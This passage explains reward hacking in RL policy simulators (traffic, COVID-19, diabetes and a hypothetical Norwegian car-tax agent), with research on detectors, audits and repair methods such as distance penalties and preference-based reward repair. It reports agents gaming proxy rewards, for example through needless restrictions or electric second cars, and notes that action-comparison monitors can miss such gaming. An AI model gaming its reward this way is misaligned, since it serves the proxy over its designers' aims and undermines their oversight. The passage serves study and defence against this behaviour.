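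Later accounts describe a less attractive policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that an agent trained on the proxy that omits political cost keeps restrictions strict even when infection rates are low. Short, early restrictions and long, unnecessary ones both score badly on the true reward, so a designer has to look at the restrictions day by day to tell the two policies apart.

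The diabetes experiments make the disagreement over the true reward even clearer. Pan and colleagues trained an agent to reduce the patient's health risk, but took the true reward to be the cost of treatment for a patient with little money. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, treatment became more expensive overall, which implies that these agents used more than about 4,200 extra units for each visit avoided. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, with cost as the proxy and health risk as the true reward. Spending more to keep the patient healthier therefore counts as gaming the reward in the first experiment but is the intended behavior in the second.

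### Why a positive correlation is not enough

A positive correlation between the proxy and the aim does not rule out reward hacking, as the earlier purchase-tax example showed. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs of an agent, once very early in training and once at its highest proxy score. It was lower after training but still high, and it was mostly positive even where the agent had gamed its reward. The exception was the highway reward based on average speed, where the correlation was negative and the gaming was among the worst.

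One likely reason is that all 30 runs came from the same agent, so the correlation partly reflects luck. If the virus happens to spread slowly in a COVID-19 run, both rewards will probably be high, whatever the agent's strategy.

Suppose a weak agent scores 5, 6 and 7 on the proxy in three runs and the same on the true reward. A stronger agent scores 8, 9 and 10 on the proxy but 2, 3 and 4 on the true reward. The correlation between proxy and true reward is 1 for each agent separately. Across all six runs it is −0.54, because the stronger agent does better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. The designer should therefore calculate the correlation across runs from several agents of different strengths.

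### Comparing the agent with a reference strategy

A low true reward is hard to interpret without a baseline. Under the looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues mentioned earlier, an agent has hacked its reward if it earns less true reward than a reference strategy, provided that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated under that strategy. This threshold makes practical sense because a government that would do worse with the agent could keep its current policy.

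They applied this test to three of Pan and colleagues' simulators. The reference strategies imitated human driving, a standard insulin controller, and a mix of real and hand-written pandemic policies. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with higher (less negative) numbers being better:

| Simulator | Reference strategy | Agent trained on the proxy | Agent trained on the true reward |
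|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The agents in these experiments began training as copies of the reference strategy, so optimising the proxy made them much worse. The researchers tuned the training settings to ensure reward hacking, so the table shows how bad it can get, not how often it happens. The COVID-19 scores also include the contested political cost.

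A real government may have no true reward to compute, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could detect problematic agents from their actions alone. They gave the program a trusted agent with acceptable behaviour and had it classify other agents as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers had labelled these agents by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

At regular points in a run, the program calculates how likely the trusted agent and the tested agent are to take each possible action in the same situation. It measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities with either the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger formula. It then summarises the run by either the average distance or the range, the gap between the largest and smallest distances. A high result suggests that the tested agent is problematic.

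The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen problematic agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%, and a perfect detector would score 100%.

| Case | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, narrow scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
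| Merging, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, wrong concept | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

In the COVID-19 case, the test set had only six problematic and seven acceptable agents, which make 42 pairs with one of each. The detector that used the average Jensen–Shannon distance ranked 19 pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing, while the one that used the range of the Hellinger distance ranked 37 correctly.

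The range may work better here because the gaming agents acted much like the trusted one on most days and very differently on the few days when they imposed early restrictions. An average over the whole run would hide those days. But each detector scored below 60% in at least one case. Choosing the right one in advance would require agents already labelled as good or bad, and labelling them requires some version of the true reward.

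*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) reports detectors that caught 81.7% of reward hacking across 15 environments, with 78.4% of their alarms correct. The share of correct alarms would be lower where reward hacking is rarer.

Comparing actions can also miss small changes that add up. In the diabetes simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found a strategy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference strategy in each situation, but over time it pushed the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Comparing blood sugar levels under the two strategies revealed the problem, so a designer should compare outcomes as well as actions.

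Even a good measure of distance cannot show whether an unusual agent is better or worse. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three agents in each of four small grid worlds: a safe one, one that gamed its reward and one trained on the true reward. The study looked for a penalty on distance from the safe agent that would rank the agent trained on the true reward first, but in many cases no such penalty existed. An unusual strategy is therefore a reason to investigate an agent, but not to reject it automatically.

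### An audit for the electric-car agent

The table applies these checks to an agent rewarded for a rising electric share. The reference strategy could be the taxes Norway actually adopted. The designer should run the agent's strategy and the reference strategy from the same starting points. If the simulation involves chance, the designer should run each at least 30 times, with the same random events for both.

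| What to log | Pattern that signals trouble | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars and all other cars, separately | The share rises but the number of other cars does not fall | Households are buying electric second cars |
| Fuel burned and distance driven | The share rises but fuel use stays level or increases | Electric cars are replacing cars that people rarely drove |
| Age of the cars in use | Petrol and diesel cars get older than under the reference strategy | Owners are keeping old cars to avoid a tax |
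| Households without a car, by income | The number rises sharply among poorer households | The agent is pricing people out of driving |
| Public cost per litre of fuel saved | The cost rises quickly as the share grows | Subsidies are paying for changes that save little fuel |
| Taxes and prices at every step | Sudden swings, or settings that stay at their limits | The agent is exploiting the timing of rewards or an unrealistic range |
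| All the above for five years after the rewarded period | Sales collapse or fuel use rebounds | The agent has moved purchases forward to improve its final score |
| All the above for agents of different strengths | Stronger agents have a higher share but save less fuel | Optimisation is separating the proxy from the aim |

None of these patterns proves that the agent has gamed its reward. The average age of petrol cars, for instance, may rise because nobody is buying new ones. Fuel use and the number of households without a car would help the designer judge whether this is a problem. The designer should therefore look at several rows together and watch a few complete runs, including those with the highest proxy reward.

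Before seeing the results, the designer also has to decide which patterns count as failures. Otherwise they can easily explain away a bad result from an agent with an impressive electric share. If they retrain the agent until it passes the audit, the audit measures become targets too, so they should hold back at least one measure for a final test.

All these checks need a measure of the aim that is independent of the proxy. The COVID-19 simulator records the true number of infections for evaluation, while the simulated government receives only test results. The Norwegian car model may have no such measure, for instance if it treats fuel use as a fixed amount per petrol car or does not track household income. The designer would then need evidence from outside the model, such as household surveys, a panel of transport experts who judge complete runs, or a trial in one city.

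## Repairing a reward that has been gamed

If an audit shows that a proxy reward left out something the simulator tracks, the simplest repair is to rewrite the formula. For example, if an agent raised the share of cars that are electric by adding electric second cars, the designer can instead reward a fall in the number of non-electric cars and train the agent again. But the new formula may have its own flaws, and often nobody can write down everything the policymaker cares about. The designer then needs another source of information, such as past practice or people's judgements of simulated runs. Researchers have tested several repairs of this kind in the traffic, COVID-19 and diabetes simulators, where agents trained on the flawed proxies did far worse than a reference strategy.

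### Staying close to a reference strategy

In Laidlaw and colleagues' account, a designer chooses a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour, such as people driving normally, and picking a number that tracks the aim under that behaviour. Their definition of reward hacking therefore requires not only that the agent does worse than the reference strategy, but also that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r across the situations and actions that the reference strategy produces.

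The correlation requirement excludes rewards that never made sense, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The definition doesn't limit how wrong the proxy can be in situations that the reference strategy never produces, such as cars stopping permanently on a slip road.

This suggests a repair, which is to penalise the agent for behaving in ways that are rare under the reference strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that justifies the penalty:

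true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the reference strategy, in standard deviations of each reward under that strategy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how differently the two strategies spend their time. To calculate it, the designer takes the difference between the two strategies' shares of time for each combination of situation and action, squares it, divides it by the reference strategy's share, and adds up the results.

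In an invented example, the reference strategy is past tax policy. The proxy reward is +1 in a year when the electric share rises and −1 otherwise. The true reward is +1 in a year when cars burn less fuel than the year before and −1 otherwise. The two agree in 80% of years under past policy, so r is 0.6. The table compares three new strategies, all of which raise the electric share every year:

| | Past policy | Second cars | Same mix | Ideal |
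|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rises, fuel use falls | 40% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Share rises, fuel use does not fall | 10% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Share does not rise, fuel use falls | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share does not rise, fuel use does not fall | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Proxy gain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True gain | 0 | −1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| χ² | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Guaranteed true gain | 0 | −2.33 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

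The proxy gives all three new strategies the same score, but the bound separates them because the second-car strategy spends all its time in a kind of year that was rare under past policy. However, the bound ranks the ideal strategy below the one that keeps the same mix of good and bad years, because nothing in the proxy or in past policy shows which kind of year is better. The penalty therefore prevents the disaster but gives up some of the possible gain.

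To use the bound in training, Laidlaw and colleagues have the agent maximise:

proxy return − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference strategy. The penalty is zero when the correlation is perfect and grows as the correlation weakens. The bound doesn't cover an agent that does something the reference strategy never does, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

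### Why comparing actions is not enough

A simpler penalty compares only the actions that the two strategies would choose in the same situation. Chatbot developers commonly use this kind of penalty, but in a long simulation, small differences in actions can add up, as they did for the agent that gave a diabetes patient slightly too little insulin.

Suppose past governments raised a car tax by €500 in half of all years and cut it by €500 in the other half, while the agent raises it in 70% of years. After ten years, the tax is at least €3,000 above its starting level in 38% of the agent's runs, compared with 5% under past policy, even though the change may look modest in any single year. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based only on differences in actions can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

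They tested penalties on actions, on situations, and on situations and actions together. For each, they tried both χ² and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure that grows more slowly when the agent does something the reference strategy rarely does. If the agent visits a situation 100 times as often as the reference strategy instead of 10 times, the ratio that χ² uses grows tenfold, while the logarithm that KL uses only doubles. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, and higher (less negative) numbers are better:

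| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID-19 | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference strategy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Penalty on actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Penalty on situations, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 |
| Penalty on situations, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 |
| Penalty on both, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Penalty on both, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
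| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. But in the COVID-19 and diabetes simulators, agents trained with penalties on actions performed only about as well as they did at the start. The best penalties closed 84% of the gap between the reference strategy and training on the true reward in traffic, 86% in diabetes and only 21% in COVID-19.

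These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report them for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A ministry without a true reward couldn't identify that strength. Some failures are also not visible in the medians. With the KL penalty on situations, the standard deviation across the five traffic runs was 22.6 thousand, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

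### Correcting the proxy with people's comparisons

A penalty on distance leaves the flawed formula in place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that changes the formula itself, called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the designer's proxy and adds a correction that a neural network learns from people's judgements:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
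2. Simulate some runs with this agent and some with a reference strategy.
3. Show people pairs of runs, one of each kind, and ask which run is better.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far, add it to the original proxy and start again.

If the proxy scores a simulated run with many second cars above a run of past policy, but officials prefer past policy, the correction could fix the ranking by raising the score of past policy or lowering that of the second-car run. The method favours lowering the second-car run's score, on the assumption that most gamed rewards score bad behaviour too highly. It is also designed to leave the proxy unchanged for pairs of runs that are already ranked correctly.

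Repairing a gamed reward by raising the score of past policy can teach the agent to copy that policy. In a small tomato-watering test, the reference robot watered only some of the tomatoes. With a standard fitting method, the correction rewarded whatever the reference robot did, so the agent followed its route and ignored the other tomatoes.

The method needed many comparisons. The last column assumes that each takes two minutes:

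| Simulator | Comparisons per round | Hours per round |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 361 | 12 |
| Diabetes | 1,521 | 51 |
| COVID-19 | 6,241 | 208 |

In the experiments, a program rather than a person chose between runs. It used the true reward, with some random errors, and was more likely to pick the better run when the difference was large. The 6,241 comparisons in the COVID-19 simulator involved only 79 runs of each strategy, so real officials could save time by ranking all 158 runs, which would take around 1,000 comparisons if they were consistent.

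The main alternative is to discard the proxy and learn the whole reward from comparisons. After two rounds, repaired proxies produced clearly better agents than this method in the COVID-19 and diabetes simulators, and about equally good ones in traffic. Two rounds in the COVID-19 simulator still used 12,482 comparisons. Learning from scratch was also less stable, and more comparisons sometimes made the agent worse. In the tomato test, after about 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward gave points for being next to a tomato, so the robot stayed beside one.

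After the first round of comparisons, no rival method did significantly better than the repair in any simulator over nine repetitions. The rivals included agents trained with the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, which had the advantage that they were tuned using the true reward.

The repair failed in the tomato test when the starting proxy was a random formula, so the designer's formula has to contain some useful information. Results in the same test also got worse when the simulated judges became noisy enough that their accuracy on a pair they had judged correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%. In the diabetes simulator, a new agent trained on the repaired reward eventually got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so a designer should repeat the audit after any longer training.

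### Planning for the worst plausible true reward

Liu and colleagues keep the original proxy but don't trust it. They consider every true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference strategy, and look for the strategy that does best in the worst case:

maximise over strategies (minimum over plausible true rewards (expected true return))

This seems to require checking endless possible rewards, but Liu and colleagues found a formula for the minimum. If p is the proxy gain in standard deviations, then the worst possible true gain, also in standard deviations, is:

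r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

This closely resembles the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues, but it gives the exact worst case, while theirs can be too pessimistic. In the example with past tax policy, the strategy that keeps the same mix has a worst case of 0.6, which is also its actual gain. The earlier bound guaranteed only 0.33. The worst case is −1.66 for the second-car strategy and 0.03 for the ideal one.

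If the agent does something that the reference strategy never does, nothing limits how bad the true reward could be. Liu and colleagues therefore also developed a linear version, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known measures, such as infections and the level of restrictions, with unknown, non-negative weights. The agent is then trained to do well under the worst weights that fit the correlation, which excludes absurd rewards. These weights also show which measure would reduce the true reward most if it mattered more than the designer thought. In the COVID-19 simulator, that measure was usually the level of restrictions.

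Both methods, like the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, have to estimate how much time the agent spends in each situation compared with the reference strategy. A second neural network does this by learning to tell the two strategies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that this network had trained too little in the original version of the penalty, so they also tested a version with more training. The table shows the true rewards, which are on a different scale from the earlier table in the traffic simulator:

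| Method | Traffic | COVID-19 | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference strategy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 |
| Distance penalty | −666 | −12.8 | −49.7 |
| Distance penalty, better-trained network | −799 | −11.1 | −48.3 |
| Worst-case method | −750 | −11.0 | −48.2 |
| Linear worst-case method | −675 | −9.9 | not tested |

In the COVID-19 simulator, the original distance penalty did worse than the reference strategy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The linear method did best there, but the original penalty slightly outperformed the linear method in the traffic simulator.

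The worst-case method had a much clearer advantage on the measure it was built for. In traffic, its worst possible true gain was −268 standard deviations, compared with −19,600 for the original penalty. But a strategy that copied the reference would score zero, so training didn't find the best strategy by this measure, and the method doesn't offer a government much of a guarantee.

The linear method achieved positive worst-case gains, of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the COVID-19 simulator, when the true reward could depend only on measures already in the proxy. When Liu and colleagues allowed it to depend also on commute time or political cost, which the proxies omit, the gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The method can protect a ministry that gives its measures the wrong weights, but it works less well when the proxy leaves out one of the ministry's aims.

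The designer also has to choose r, and a bad choice can make the method harmful. Liu and colleagues trained agents with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9. Only two of the nine beat the reference strategy in traffic, and three did in each of the other simulators. Picking the value with the best worst-case score, which doesn't require the true reward, produced an agent that beat the reference strategy in all three simulators.

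Alternatively, people can score a sample of situations, and the designer can calculate the correlation between their scores and the proxy. A correlation of 0.6 across 100 independent situations has a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.71. Consecutive years of one simulated run are not independent, so the sample should come from many runs.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

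The idea of preparing for several possible true rewards is older. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that a written reward is only evidence of what the designer wants, and that an agent should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. A reward that worked well in those situations may be a poor guide in others.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out the reasoning. The method assumes that designers tend to choose a proxy that leads to good results in the environment where they test it. It starts with a prior probability for each possible true reward, then raises the probability of those under which the written proxy would have been a sensible choice:

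P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose a designer tests the electric share of cars as a reward in a simulator where the total number of cars is fixed. A higher share there means both more electric cars and fewer petrol cars, so the designer's choice of reward is equally good evidence for either aim. If the agent later moves to a simulator where the fleet can grow, it should remain unsure which aim is right. A cautious agent would then avoid abolishing the purchase tax on all cars, because this would add cars of both kinds, which meets the first aim but not the second.

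Liu and colleagues also plan for a set of possible true rewards, but they define the set by correlation with the proxy under past behaviour. Inverse reward design defines the set by the environments where the designer tested the proxy, and assigns each reward a probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that inverse reward design can reduce side effects and reward hacking.

Inverse reward design is less suitable for a reward that an agent has already gamed in the simulator where the designer developed it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that the method assumes the proxy leads to nearly the best behaviour in its original setting, which is not true in the traffic, COVID-19 and diabetes simulators. The method suits a ministry that wants to take a reward that worked in one country and use it in another with different cars or power stations.

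A ministry could also write a separate reward for each setting. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats such rewards as several observations of one underlying aim and combines them. The study found that this was easier for designers than writing a single reward for all settings and led to better results.

### Does staying near past practice rule out new policies?

Governments use simulators to find policies they haven't tried, so one objection to these repairs is that a penalty for departing from past practice could exclude the policies that would help most.

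Laidlaw and colleagues concede part of this. They show that if every improvement requires something the reference strategy never does, their bound can't identify any improvements. In some cases it can't even when the reference strategy occasionally does the right thing. They reply that the penalty can at least prevent reward hacking, and that it also allowed real improvements in their experiments. The size of such improvements probably depends on how far the best strategy is from past practice, which may be why the penalty closed so little of the gap in the COVID-19 simulator.

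Weakening the penalty doesn't solve the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that this gives the agent more freedom to find good new policies, but also to exploit the flawed proxy. It also reports that updating the reference strategy to the agent's latest one after each round made little difference to the methods that used a penalty.

Preference-Based Reward Repair avoids most of the objection because it uses the reference strategy only for comparison. The agent can explore freely, and people then judge the result. Replacing the reference strategy with one that acted almost at random barely affected performance. Acting this way would be unacceptable in a real country but is harmless in a simulator.

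The reference strategy can still limit the outcome, because the method learns mainly from the proxy's mistakes. Once the agent beats the reference strategy and the proxy ranks the two correctly, further comparisons may provide no new information, even if a better policy exists. Comparing the agent with several reference strategies might help.

The linear method of Liu and colleagues is another partial answer. If officials can list every measure that matters, the agent can use it to estimate the value of an unfamiliar policy from its effects on those measures. A ministry using a penalty can also broaden the reference strategy with policies from other countries. If a certain kind of year makes up 5% of the resulting mix, an agent that brings it about every year has a χ² of 19, which is a heavy but finite penalty. The designer must then check that the proxy still tracks the aim across the broader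 mix.

### Repairs for the electric-car agent

Suppose an audit finds that the agent rewarded for a higher electric share has led many Norwegian households to buy second cars, and the ministry has only its own past policy to guide it. The ministry could use a distance penalty or the worst-case method. Either would discourage the agent from abolishing the purchase tax on all cars, since Norway has long taxed conventional cars more heavily than electric ones.

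The designer first has to turn the historical record into a strategy that the simulator can run. Norway's past taxes are a single run, and if the reference strategy repeated them exactly, any other tax would be infinitely far from it. The designer would therefore have to add variation, for example by letting each year's tax vary within a range that governments of the time might have accepted. The record also contains no government decisions on battery range or the price of a car before tax, which is another reason to remove these from the agent's controls.

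Estimating r from historical data is harder. Statistics Norway's figures on distance driven go back to 2005, which gives about 20 yearly changes to compare with changes in the electric share. If the correlation were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.07 to 0.77. As r rises across this range, the recommended penalty falls only moderately, from 1.0 to 0.64 standard deviations of the proxy reward. But at the low end, the bound guarantees almost no improvement, whatever the agent does. With only historical data, the ministry can reasonably hope to avoid a disaster but has little basis for trusting a large predicted gain.

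A panel of officials makes it possible to correct the reward itself. The officials could compare ten-year runs of the agent with runs of past policy on the numbers of both kinds of car, fuel use, public spending and households without a car. With 19 runs of each, a full set of comparisons would take about 12 hours per round. A car-market model with few variables might need fewer comparisons, but no study has tested this.

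The officials would sometimes disagree, and averaging several answers per pair would reduce the noise but take more hours. A panel with less time could score a sample of simulated years to estimate r, or decide when to stop training.

Like an audit, a panel can't make up for what the simulator leaves out, because the correction can only use the simulator's variables. Suppose officials suspect that a run is pricing poorer households out of driving. If the model doesn't track who loses access to a car, they can't teach the agent to avoid this. The ministry would have to extend the model before it could repair the reward.
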